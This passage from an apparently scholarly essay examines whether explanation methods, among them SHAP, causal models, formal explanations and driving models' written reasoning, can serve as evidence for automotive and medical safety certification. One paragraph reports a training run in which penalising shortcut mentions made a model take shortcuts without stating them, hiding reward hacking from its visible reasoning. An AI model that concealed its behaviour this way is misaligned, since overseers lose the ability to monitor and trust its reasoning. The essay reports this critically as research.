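4. On those inputs, the explanation is wrong about the model.
5. Users cannot tell which inputs these are, so they cannot trust the explanation when a mistake could cause serious harm.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. It is wrong in one case out of ten, and a user who looks at a single case does not know whether the explanation is wrong there. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that an explanation approximates the model and therefore loses information, so it must deviate from the model on some inputs.

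The second premise treats an explanation as a rival model that makes its own predictions. This is true of a decision tree that imitates a network, but many useful statements about a network make no predictions. One example is "in these 10,000 frames, hiding the guardrail never moves the reported lane boundary by more than 5 cm". Nobody could steer a car with this statement, and it leaves out nearly everything the network computes, yet it can be entirely true. In symbols, Rudin's argument concerns the claim

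*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*

whereas the statement about guardrails has the form

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the guardrail)| ≤ 5 cm for every *x* in a stated set

The second claim can hold even if no simple *g* satisfies the first. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or region of inputs.

This reply works only if developers state the set and test the claim on it. If the 10,000 frames are an independent random sample from the conditions of use, and none breaks the limit, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of such frames would. A heat map that a clinician sees beside an X-ray has no such limit, and the clinician cannot tell whether that particular map is wrong. Rudin's fifth premise therefore remains strong for explanations that users rely on case by case, but is weaker for limited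 claims that engineers test in advance.

Rudin instead proposes using models that people can read directly, and the 2019 paper argues that these are often just as accurate on structured data with meaningful variables. Hospital records fit this description better than camera images do. Jia and colleagues also prefer an interpretable model when it performs about as well as an opaque one. However, Jacovi and Goldberg warn that developers must verify interpretability before relying on it. Attention weights, for example, control how strongly parts of a text influence a network's internal calculations. Some researchers regarded them as a direct view of the network's reasoning until later experiments cast doubt on this.

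### Formal explanations

A formal explanation replaces the approximation with a proof. It is a set *S* of inputs that guarantees the model's answer, whatever values the other inputs take:

for every *z* in *D*, if *zᵢ* = *xᵢ* for all *i* in *S*, then *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the actual input, *f* gives the predicted class, and *D* is the range of inputs that the proof covers. For example, a proof might show that a model will recommend continuing ventilation for a patient with a given oxygen level and breathing rate, whatever the other measurements are.

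Software can find such a set by elimination. It starts with every input fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, it checks whether any permitted values of the released inputs could change the answer. If they could, it fixes the input it just released again. At the end, no single input that is still fixed can be released without losing the guarantee.

The resulting claim has no exceptions within *D*, so Rudin's argument does not apply to it. But the claim's value depends on what *D* contains. If the free pixels can take any value, they can form patterns that no camera would record, and *S* may have to include much of the image to rule them out. Developers can instead let each free pixel vary only slightly, which usually makes *S* smaller but also weakens the guarantee.

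A proof that some inputs are enough to guarantee a model's answer also does not show that the model ignores the rest. For the detector that accepts either paint or a guardrail, software could prove that the paint alone guarantees the answer in a particular frame. The proof would be correct, but the detector would still use a guardrail wherever the paint was missing.

Computing time limits the size of the models that can be explained this way. For networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, checking whether any permitted input could change the answer is NP-complete, so known exact methods can take exponentially longer as the number of units grows. Elimination also requires one such check for each measurement or pixel. A model that reads 40 measurements from a hospital record needs only 40 checks. Published image experiments in 2025 typically used networks much smaller than those that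 cars use for perception, and benchmark pictures of 28 × 28 or 32 × 32 pixels, which need 784 or 1,024 checks. A full high-definition frame has about 2.07 million pixels, so it would take 24 days even if each check took only one second. Grouping the pixels into 1,000 patches would reduce this to 17 minutes, but the explanation would then be too coarse to separate a worn marking from the road beside it.

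### Written reasoning by driving models

Some driving models generate a written reason for each plan. Alpamayo R1, a model with ten billion parameters, takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. It predicts the car's path over the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points and produces a short explanation, such as that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. Such an explanation can be coherent without being faithful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines reasoning as faithful if the written steps capture the model's internal decision-making.

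In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether Alpamayo R1's explanation changes when its planned path does. They ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving clips, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of degradation: darkness, excessive brightness, light fog, heavy fog, and four levels of noise. This gave 15,968 comparisons. They counted an explanation as changed if even one word differed. They fixed the random seed so that random variation between runs could not cause the changes.

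| Explanation | Comparisons | Mean path deviation | Median path deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10,525 | 4.1 m | 2.2 m |
| Changed | 5,443 | 21.8 m | 15.4 m |

The mean deviation was 5.3 times as large when the explanation changed. However, these figures are not the distance between the two paths at a typical moment. Priyadershi and Frtunikj define deviation as the norm of the difference between whole trajectories, which combines all 64 points:

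deviation = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*₆₄²)

where *d*ₜ is the distance between the two paths at point *t*. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives a typical distance of about 2.7 m when the explanation changed and 0.5 m when it did not. Their other results support this reading. Both paths were on average only about 2 m from the one the car actually took, so they could not have been more than about 4 m apart on average, yet the mean deviation over all comparisons was about 10 m.

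Priyadershi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between reasoning consistency and the reliability of the path, which they later call "trajectory safety". That correlation comes from only eight pairs of averages, one for each kind of degradation. Across individual comparisons the correlation was 0.53, so changes in the text account for about 28% of the variation in how far the path deviated. Averaging over nearly 2,000 clips removes most of the differences between clips, and heavier degradation tends to alter both the text and the path, so the averages can correlate closely even when the text predicts the path in any one clip only moderately well.

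Deviation also does not measure safety directly, because it compares two plans by the same model without showing which is better. A closer measure is how much each degradation increased the error relative to the recorded path. Across the same eight conditions, the correlation between this increase and the share of changed explanations is about 0.80, calculated from the paper's figures. In darkness, 39% of the explanations changed, but the average error grew by only 5 cm, which could be due to chance.

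Priyadershi and Frtunikj also treated every changed explanation as an alarm, and counted a deviation above 5 m (about 0.6 m per point) as unsafe:

| Condition | Unsafe deviations caught | False alarms among other clips |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest noise | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Heavy fog | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Heaviest noise | 63.3% | 27.1% |
| All eight conditions | 64.7% | 10.2% |

With the heaviest noise, about 71 of every 100 clips had an unsafe deviation, and the alarm missed 26 of them. The model wrote phrases such as "the lane ahead is clear" with the same confidence for clean and degraded images, so a reader could not tell from the text that the images were poor.

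A car on the road could not use this alarm as it stands, because the car would have no clean copy of each image for comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations across consecutive frames instead. Speed is another obstacle, because the model took 8 to 15 seconds to process each input. The experiment used artificial degradations. It also did not let the planned path affect what the cameras saw next, so it does not show how errors would build up during a drive.

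None of this establishes that the written reason determines the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the relationship correlational, since the text and the path may both depend on the same internal signals. When they limited the model's text to a single token (a word or part of a word), the average error rose from 2.06 m to 2.33 m, so writing a reason appears to help. But the benefit might come from the extra computation rather than the text's content. They note that a stronger test would have the model write meaningless text of the same length.

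Developers could test more directly whether the reason's content affects the path by keeping the images fixed and editing the reason, for example from following a vehicle to driving on a clear road. If the path stayed the same, the reason would probably only describe a decision made elsewhere in the network. If the path changed as the new reason implies, that would be evidence that the content matters, although the model could still use information that the reason omits.

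Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts then fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). A manufacturer that penalised a driving model for alarming explanations might likewise remove the warnings and leave the dangerous plans in place.

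## Whether an explanation is the right kind of evidence

Two alarms each read the same two smoke sensors. One sounds only if both sensors fire, and the other sounds if either does. A safety requirement states that the loss of one sensor shall not silence the alarm, and only the second alarm meets it:

| Sensors that fire | "Both" alarm | "Either" alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 |
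| Both | 1 | 1 |

An engineer explains each alarm with SHAP at a moment when both sensors are firing. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each input its average effect on the output. Here an input that has not yet been added counts as zero. Two sensors can be added in two orders, so the first sensor's score is

φ₁ = ½ [*f*(first only) − *f*(neither)] + ½ [*f*(both) − *f*(second only)]

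The first sensor scores ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 0.5 for the "both" alarm and ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.5 for the "either" alarm. The second sensor also scores 0.5 for each alarm.

These scores are exact, so a more faithful calculation would not change them. But an assessor who reads "0.5 and 0.5" cannot tell which alarm is safe, because one number per sensor does not show how the sensors combine. The explanation is therefore the wrong type of evidence for this requirement. Two tests, each with a different sensor disconnected, would show which alarm is safe.

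### Scores for pairs of inputs

A richer output can solve the problem. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, extend Shapley scores to pairs of inputs. With two sensors, the pair's score is

*f*(both) − *f*(first only) − *f*(second only) + *f*(neither)

This gives +1 for the "both" alarm, whose sensors need each other, and −1 for the "either" alarm, whose sensors can replace each other.

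With three sensors, this index can give the same single and pair scores to alarms that behave differently. Suppose one alarm sounds when any two of its three sensors fire, and another sounds only when all three do. Only the first still works after losing a sensor. But when all three sensors fire, the index gives both alarms 0 for each sensor and ⅓ for each pair. An older formula for pairs, the Shapley interaction index, does distinguish them, giving each pair 0 in the first alarm and ½ in the second.

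Before running an explanation method on the real model, developers can check whether it is able to show that a requirement is met. They write down two small models, one that meets the requirement and one that breaks it, and work out what the method would output for each. If the outputs are identical, the method cannot show that the requirement is met.

Estimating pair scores on a large model adds further errors. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) used planted "both" and "either" rules to test language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. When such a model is almost certain, redundancy is hard to see. In one illustration, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, although the log-odds, a measure of the underlying evidence, fall from 4.5 to 2.8. Calculating in log-odds instead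 of probabilities recovered "either" rules more reliably but "both" rules less reliably. A developer therefore also has to choose the scale to suit the requirement.

The problem extends well beyond toy alarms. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and which treat inputs separately when the model does. They prove that, among models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, many pairs have the same scores for an example but respond in completely different ways when an input changes. Someone who sees only the scores therefore cannot be sure of predicting that response better than by random guessing. The paper cites a clinical-trial analysis that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no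 effect on patients' survival, an inference that is not valid in general.

The theorem concerns the worst case, because it requires a conclusion that holds for every model in the class, so attributions could still be informative about the networks that training tends to produce. But the team also found failures on eight standard datasets, and reported that querying the model many times can work better once the user has stated exactly what they want to know.

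### Pearl's three levels of causal question

Testers can easily disconnect a smoke sensor, but many driving hazards begin with conditions such as fog or glare, which they mostly know from recordings. What they can conclude then depends on how the recordings arose. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels, illustrated here for a driving model:

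| Level | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(*y* ∣ *x*) | How often does the planned path go wrong in foggy clips? |
| Intervention | P(*y* ∣ do(*x*)) | How often would it go wrong if testers added fog? |
| Counterfactual | P(*y*ₓ ∣ *x*′, *y*′) | The path went wrong in this foggy clip. Would it have done so in clear air? |

The "do" means that someone sets *x* to a value rather than just observing it. In the last row, *x*′ and *y*′ are what actually happened, and *y*ₓ is what would have happened under *x*. Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

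Suppose a model errs in 10% of night clips and 2% of day clips, whether or not there is fog. If 80% of the foggy clips but only 20% of the clear ones were filmed at night, the model errs in 8.4% of foggy clips and 3.6% of clear ones. Fog appears to more than double the error rate, but adding fog to a clip would not make an error more likely. A better demister would therefore not reduce the errors, though brighter headlights might.

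Analysts can correct for this if they know that darkness is the only thing that affects both fog and errors:

P(error ∣ do(fog)) = Σ P(error ∣ fog, *z*) P(*z*), summed over *z* = night and day

If half of all clips were recorded at night, this gives 6%, as does the same calculation for clear air. The correction depends on an assumption about causes, which the clips alone may not be enough to test. An experiment avoids the problem because the testers decide which clips get the fog.

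Even an experiment may not answer a counterfactual question. Suppose fog is added to a random selection of clips, and the path goes wrong in 30% of those clips and 10% of the rest. Anywhere from two-thirds to all of the failures in fog could then have been avoided without it. Pearl points out that researchers cannot rerun a drug trial on the same patients without the drug, but software testers can run the same clip with and without fog, keeping the random seed fixed. This answers the counterfactual question for the model, though not for the road, where other drivers would have slowed down in real fog.

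### What the car standards ask for

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers triggering conditions as well as hazards. A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes a weakness in equipment that is otherwise working as designed, such as low sun that dazzles a camera. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024), the standard also recommends analysing whether a model's decisions rest on relevant data rather than artefacts.

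ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI components. It proposes a "causal model" of where an AI system's weaknesses come from. Priyadershi and colleagues quote its description of a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness, which results in an AI error that can spread through the system. They report that the specification also requires safety analysis to identify these errors, faults and weaknesses. For a lane detector, low sun might wash out the image, leading to a missed marking and then a wrong steering angle.

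A ranking that puts "low sun" first does not describe this chain, because it leaves out the washed-out image and does not show whether the sun caused the errors or merely tended to be low on the roads where they happened. Priyadershi and colleagues call this mismatch the evidence-type gap.

The specification is new and may change. ISO published it in December 2024, and ISO already lists it as due for revision.

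### Nineteen criteria and six methods

To find out where the gap matters, Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 criteria from ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 and AMLAS, and spread them over seven stages of a system's life. The four criteria for hazard identification ask for:

- a directed chain of cause and effect from an input condition to the hazardous behaviour;
- a number for the size of the effect;
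- control for confounding, the problem that darkness caused in the fog example;
- a list of triggering conditions.

They then scored six types of explanation against every criterion. A method satisfies a criterion (2 points) if its form of output inherently contains what the criterion asks for, partly satisfies it (1 point) if the output suggests it without guaranteeing it, and otherwise fails (0 points). For example, a structural causal model satisfies the first criterion because its graph consists of arrows. A counterfactual explanation partly satisfies it because it shows one path at a time, and SHAP fails because a ranking has no arrows. The totals over all 19 criteria are:

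| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing, which names the cause of an outcome | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasoning from the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM, a kind of saliency map | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Priyadershi and colleagues class the top two methods as causal. At each stage, they compare the best causal method with the best of the other four:

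gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / (2 × number of criteria)

For hazard identification, the structural causal model scores 8 out of 8 and the best alternative, the counterfactual explanation, scores 3, a gap of (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%. They conclude that a stage needs causal explanations if the gap is at least 30%. Incident investigation and data management also qualify, with gaps of 50% each. At the other four stages the gap is zero or negative, so the best alternative does at least as well on this measure. SHAP, for instance, is acceptable for defining safety requirements and for verification.

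SHAP was the most common method in one review of 84 papers on explaining self-driving systems. Priyadershi and colleagues found no use of structural causal models or causal tracing at any stage in that review or in a second survey.

The three verdicts do not depend on the exact threshold, since any value up to 50% selects the same stages. They also stay the same if any single score changes by one point. But changing two scores could reduce the gap for incident investigation to 25% and the gap for data management to 17%, both below the threshold.

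An explanation can score highly and still be false. A causal graph with every arrow in the wrong place would still score 8 out of 8 for hazard identification, as Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge. They treat the right form as necessary but not sufficient.

### The pilot on 1,996 driving clips

The pilot tried three of the six methods on an NVIDIA driving model. The data covered 1,996 clips, each in one clean version and 39 disturbed ones, or 79,840 rows in all. The seven types of disturbance were brightness, darkness, noise, fog, motion blur, rain and blocked sensors.

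As predicted, SHAP produced a ranking, the causal model a graph, and the driving model written reasons. This provides little support for the rubric, because anyone who knows the methods could have predicted these forms of output. Priyadershi and colleagues call it a sanity check.

The more informative result is how many disturbances each analysis linked to changes in the planned path. The study built its causal model with software that infers a graph from the data. One of the software's two algorithms, PC, starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line when a statistical test finds no clear dependence between the two. A threshold, α, sets how strong the evidence must be for a line to stay. The study also used a simple comparison of the clean and disturbed versions of the clips.

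| Analysis | Disturbances recovered |
|---|---|
| Causal model, α = 0.01 (strict) | 3 of 7: brightness, darkness, noise |
| Causal model, α = 0.05 or 0.10 | 4 of 7: the same three and fog |
| Clean versus disturbed clips | 7 of 7 |

The causal model's failures are dangerous because an engineer who read the strict graph as a list of triggering conditions would wrongly conclude that fog, rain, motion blur and blocked sensors do not affect the path. Three of these disturbances never appeared at all, which Priyadershi and colleagues attribute to the statistical test. Their effects were smaller, and their severity was zero in at least 92% of the rows, which made a link harder to detect. The simple comparison avoids this dilution by setting rainy clips directly against clean ones.

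The simple comparison is stronger evidence than the researchers claim. They describe it as correlational and recommend such methods only for screening, but they ran each clip both clean and with disturbances they had added, so the comparison is an experiment and answers a question on Pearl's second level. Darkness cannot distort the result as it did in the fog example, because both versions of each clip have the same time of day.

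The experiment is still limited to disturbances that somebody thought of, and it alters only the images. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj simulated heavy fog with a visibility of about 100 m, the average path error rose by 9 cm. The car's recorded speed and the surrounding traffic still came from the original drive, so the effect of real fog could be larger or smaller.

Explanations with the right form did not always have useful content at the monitoring stage either. Written reasoning and the causal model tied for the best score at this stage, with 4 points out of 6. But among the quarter of disturbed rows with the largest path deviations, the driving model's written reason changed in only 48.4%, so a monitor that relied on such changes would have missed more than half of these deviations.

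### Who wrote and scored the criteria

The four people who wrote the criteria also did the scoring, and all four work for NVIDIA, which supplied the data and the driving model for the pilot. They disclose this and state that the rubric does not depend on any NVIDIA product. The affiliation is a smaller concern than the self-scoring, because the verdicts do not obviously favour anything NVIDIA sells, and the paper prominently reports its own causal model's poor results. But people who write a criterion with a particular method in mind are likely to find that the method satisfies it. The four scorers plan to have two or three outside raters score the methods without seeing the original scores, and promise to downgrade any verdict the raters contest.

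Outside raters may also disagree about where some criteria belong. The rubric counts its criterion on confounding towards hazard identification but cites only ISO/PAS 8800 for it, and ISO leaves hazard analysis to other standards. The cited clause covers safety analysis of the AI system, which starts once the hazards are known. The criterion would be just as reasonable in another category, but moving it would change the 62.5% figure.

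### Does "cause" mean what Pearl means?

The verdicts depend most on how one reads "cause". Priyadershi and colleagues state that they interpret the standards' requirements for causal evidence in Pearl's sense, and that other readings would favour causal methods less. Engineers described causes long before Pearl's notation existed, so this reading is a choice. ISO/PAS 8800 describes the causal model as "a conceptual model for reasoning about errors and their causes", which sounds more like a way to organise an analysis than a set of equations. A draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 lists the "identification of causal scenarios" as a step in STPA, a method in which engineers work out on paper how unsafe control actions could arise. The same draft includes saliency maps among its examples of development measures.

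Under this looser reading, a well-argued written account might count as a cause-and-effect chain. Several scores would then change at once, so the check that changed one score by one point is weak evidence that the results would hold. If the best non-causal method gained three points at hazard identification, the gap would fall to 25% and that stage would no longer qualify.

The purpose of safety analysis nevertheless supports Pearl's reading. Engineers look for causes so that they can remove them. For example, the claim that a lens hood will prevent errors in low sun is a claim about the effect of an intervention. If the errors merely coincide with low sun, the hood will not help, however well argued the explanation is.

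This argument shows that hazard analysis needs evidence from interventions, but not that it needs a structural causal model. The rubric leaves out plain experiments, the method that recovered all seven disturbances. By the same scoring rule, an experiment would satisfy the criteria on effect size and confounding. It would at least partly satisfy the other two, because it links a condition to a behaviour, though without the steps in between, and lists conditions, though only those tested. It would score 6 out of 8. If experiments counted as non-causal, that score would cut the gap to 25%. If they counted as causal, hazard identification would still need a causal method, but an experiment would do.

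A causal model is most useful when testers cannot run the experiment, such as after a crash, or when they need to know the steps between cause and effect. Even then, experiments can help to check the model's causal links.

### Versions of SHAP that intervene

Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP on Pearl's lowest level and argue that no engineering effort could raise it. This is too broad. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show that one common version of SHAP already calculates the effect of interventions on a model's inputs. If *T* is the set of inputs held at their actual values, then

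E[*Y* ∣ do(*X*_T = *x*_T)] = E[*f*(*x*_T, the other inputs drawn at random)]

where *Y* is the model's output and the random draws ignore the values in *x*_T. The equation holds because the inputs are the direct causes of the output, whatever the relations between things in the world. This is the version of SHAP that correctly gave no credit to the paint when a detector used only the guardrail.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of SHAP, one that intervenes on features and one that uses observed correlations. Chen and colleagues first replaced loan applicants' features with average values, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The model's predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional version's ranking. They then simulated a drug response determined by 40 of 1,000 genes, and the correlational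 version identified more of those 40 genes. They conclude that the choice between versions depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the process that produced the data.

Safety analysis often needs evidence about both how a model responds to its inputs and what causes those inputs. Changing the pixels in a lane detector's input shows how the detector responds to an image, but not whether low sun produces such images. In the pilot, SHAP could not show even how the driving model responds to an image, because it explained a separate statistical model of the path deviations.

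Some versions intervene on real-world variables. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes one that accounts for how those variables affect each other. Setting low sun to "present" would then also change the glare. But to calculate these scores, users need to know the causal structure, which is often what the safety analysis is meant to establish.

Moving SHAP to a higher level would not give it the right form. The scores for the two smoke alarms already came from interventions, since every term in the formula switches sensors on or off, but they still could not distinguish the safe alarm from the unsafe one. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) likewise notes that individual Shapley values cannot express whether features reinforce or duplicate each other. An assessor therefore has to check separately whether an explanation comes from observation or intervention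 and whether its output can express the requirement. Priyadershi and colleagues are right that SHAP cannot supply a cause-and-effect chain, but the reason is that every version of SHAP outputs a list.

### What certification experts expect

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on explanation methods and certification between January and March 2024. Their views fell into two main groups. Some expected explanations to have little influence on certification, either because other measures exist, such as performance thresholds, or because explanations of complex models cannot be reliable or complete enough. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, wanted to include them as only a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, because they help find defects early.

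Both groups are more cautious than the rubric, which treats one type of explanation as necessary at three stages. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, though. The experts mostly judged the methods they knew, and SHAP was a common choice because it is easy to use, although they doubted its reliability. Priyadershi and colleagues also consider SHAP inadequate at those three stages. The interviews took place before ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, so the experts could not comment on its final text. They all came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks, so other certifiers might have different views.

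The experts' main use for explanations was debugging, where the wrong kind of evidence does much less harm than in certification. A developer who sees a detector's saliency map highlight guardrails can run a test to check whether the detector depends on them. If the map was misleading, the developer has lost only a few hours. In a safety case, the same map might be the last evidence considered before approval, with no further test to expose the mistake.

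Two of the experts pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence has the form the standards demand, and assume that it is correct. No process exists to check that assumption. A manufacturer could submit a false explanation in good faith, because the explanation method may be wrong about the model. A certifier who adopted the rubric without changing this practice would accept the pilot's causal graph because it has arrows and effect sizes, and would not discover that it had missed the rain. Fresz and colleagues see two ways to assign responsibility. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, though Fresz and colleagues consider this hardly possible with current methods. Alternatively, certifiers could examine how each explanation was produced, but they would need to know the methods in depth.

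## Whether an explanation supports the requirement

An assessor may accept that a set of saliency maps is faithful to a lane detector, and still doubt that the maps support the requirement on lane errors. The inference from the explanation to the requirement has five premises:

1. The explanation is faithful to the model.
2. Its type can express what the requirement constrains.
3. It meets a criterion that the developers fixed before they saw it.
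4. The cases examined represent the operational design domain.
5. A model that relies on the right inputs is likely to behave as required.

If all five hold, the model probably meets the requirement. Developers can check the first two by testing the explanation method, but the other three also depend on the hazard and the conditions of use.

### Four combinations of behaviour and explanation

Suppose the criterion is that a lane detector should rely on the paint and not on guardrails. Safe and unsafe detectors can each pass or fail it:

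| Behaviour | Explanation consistent with the criterion | Explanation inconsistent with the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The detector follows the paint accurately | The detector follows guardrails, but only on roads where they always run parallel to the lane |
| Unsafe | The detector follows the paint but misplaces it in rain | The detector follows guardrails where roadworks have moved the lane |

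How much a consistent explanation is worth depends on how often unsafe models also produce one:

odds(safe, given consistent) = odds(safe) × P(consistent ∣ safe) / P(consistent ∣ unsafe)

Suppose 60 of 100 candidate detectors are safe, and 80% of the safe ones and 50% of the unsafe ones pass a criterion. A pass then raises the probability that a detector is safe from 60% to only 71%. If just 10% of the unsafe detectors passed, a pass would raise it to 92%. Developers therefore need a criterion that unsafe models would usually fail.

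### Shortcuts in medical images

Medical imaging has well-documented examples of models that score highly but are unsafe. Some of these models rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the available data but are not signs of the illness. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks in images used to classify skin lesions, the patient's position in those used to detect COVID-19, and chest drains in those used to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on drains mostly finds patients who already have a diagnosis. In the paper's experiments on two public collections of chest X-rays, performance fell when images containing drains were left out.

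As with the lane detector in rain, an overall score can hide this problem. If 60% of the images of collapsed lungs show a drain, and a model detects 95% of those but only 55% of the others, it detects 79% overall. Yet it misses almost half of the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

Explanations can help expose shortcuts. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) describes an earlier investigation that applied explanation methods and image-generating networks to high-scoring COVID-19 detectors and found that many relied on shortcuts. But an explanation exposes a shortcut only if the criterion used to judge the explanation rules that shortcut out. For example, a chest drain runs through the chest, so a model that relied on the drain could satisfy the criterion "the map highlights the chest".

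### Setting the criterion

A better criterion starts from the hazard, a missed collapsed lung in an untreated patient. To catch a model that relies on drains, developers could require, for example, that digitally removing the drain changes the predicted probability by no more than 0.05 in at least 95% of images that contain one. To catch a model that ignores the lung, they could require that removing the visible edge of the collapsed lung lowers the probability by at least 0.3.

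In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe a way to check many criteria at once. Developers list valid concepts and spurious ones. For each neuron, the software collects the image patches that activate it most, and a model trained on pictures and text compares those patches with the listed concepts. The software also calculates how much each neuron contributes to predictions. Ideally, every important neuron matches a valid concept and no spurious one.

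The team applied this to a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They took the valid concepts from the ABCDE rule, a checklist that doctors use to assess moles by features such as asymmetry and an irregular border. In the audit, they found that the model also relied on plasters, red skin and scale bars.

Some neurons match neither list. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that developers inspect these by hand and add their concepts to one of the lists. This is sensible for debugging, but in a safety case it would let developers declare a surprising concept valid after discovering that the model uses it. They could avoid this by freezing the lists and then auditing a newly trained model.

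### Choosing cases that represent the conditions of use

One of the team's experiments shows that the choice of test cases can easily mislead. They audited a general image classifier and found that it partly recognised oxen by palm trees, carts and Indian people, which often appeared in its training photographs of oxen. They then generated pictures that contained these things but no ox, and measured the AUC, here the probability that a random picture of an ox gets a higher "ox" score than a random picture without one. With one spurious concept per picture, the AUC stayed above 0.98, so the shortcut seemed nearly harmless. With all three together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. Similarly, a lane detector might cope with a guardrail, a shadow or worn paint separately but fail when all three occur together.

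Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, states what such a sample would have to represent. Let *A* be the assumptions about the environment, *G* the condition that the system's output must satisfy, and P(*i*) how often input *i* occurs in the operational design domain. The system is acceptably safe if

Σ P(*i*) over inputs where *A* and *G* hold / Σ P(*i*) over inputs where *A* holds ≥ *AC*

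where *AC* is the lowest acceptable success rate. Burton points out that nobody can fully characterise P for a domain as complex as driving, so every measured failure rate is an approximation. A sample of explanations has the same weakness, since even 10,000 maps from sunny highways provide no evidence about snow.

### Right inputs without the right behaviour

The fifth premise did not hold up well in a direct test. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to ignore everything outside the region an expert had marked as relevant. They then checked whether networks whose saliency maps matched that region better also performed better on new kinds of data.

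The first experiment used artificial images that contained one or two crosses. In the training images, a small box in a bottom corner indicated the number of crosses, and in the test images the box was in the opposite corner. An ordinary network learned to use the box and scored an AUC of 0, ranking every test pair the wrong way round. Most methods that steered the network towards the crosses improved both its explanation maps and its answers. One network trained on images with scrambled backgrounds gave good answers on the test images although its maps still highlighted the box, so it was a safe model with an inconsistent explanation.

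The team then used real medical images in which an illness was correlated with the hospital or with the angle of the picture, and changed that correlation for the test. The training methods again improved accuracy, but accuracy was not strongly related to how well the maps matched the experts' regions. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor performance may not always have a location in the image. For example, a hospital's scanner may change the contrast of the whole picture, including the lung. A network that relied on this contrast could still produce a map that highlights exactly the right place.

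Another possible explanation for the result is that the maps were unfaithful, meaning they did not show what the networks used. In either case, developers cannot assume that a network whose map highlights the right place will behave well in a new hospital.

### The ventilator case

Jia and colleagues provide one of the most complete public examples of explanations in a safety case. Patients who cannot breathe unaided may need a ventilator, connected to a tube in the windpipe. Clinicians who remove the tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but removing it too late prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of complications such as pneumonia. The team trained a convolutional neural network on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, to predict from 25 features whether a patient would be ready for removal of the tube (extubation) in the next hour.

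The safety requirement is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". The safety argument, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, divides this goal by stage of development and supports it with the following evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The choice of model balances performance and explainability | Scores of six types of model |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influential training cases |
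| The model performs well | The same scores |
| The model's predictions have a valid clinical basis | A ranking of the features |
| The model is robust | Counterfactual explanations for one patient |

Jia and colleagues leave the claims about data quality and software construction undeveloped and mark the claims about training and robustness as needing more evidence. A more basic gap is that no claim separately addresses removing tubes too early or too late, the hazards that the requirement should control.

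#### "Timely" has no tolerance

A tester cannot determine whether a prediction three hours late is timely. A testable requirement needs two limits, because early and late errors harm patients in different ways. For instance, it might state that no more than 5% of patients whom the model calls ready shall need the tube again within 48 hours of its removal, and that the model shall identify readiness within four hours for at least 90% of patients.

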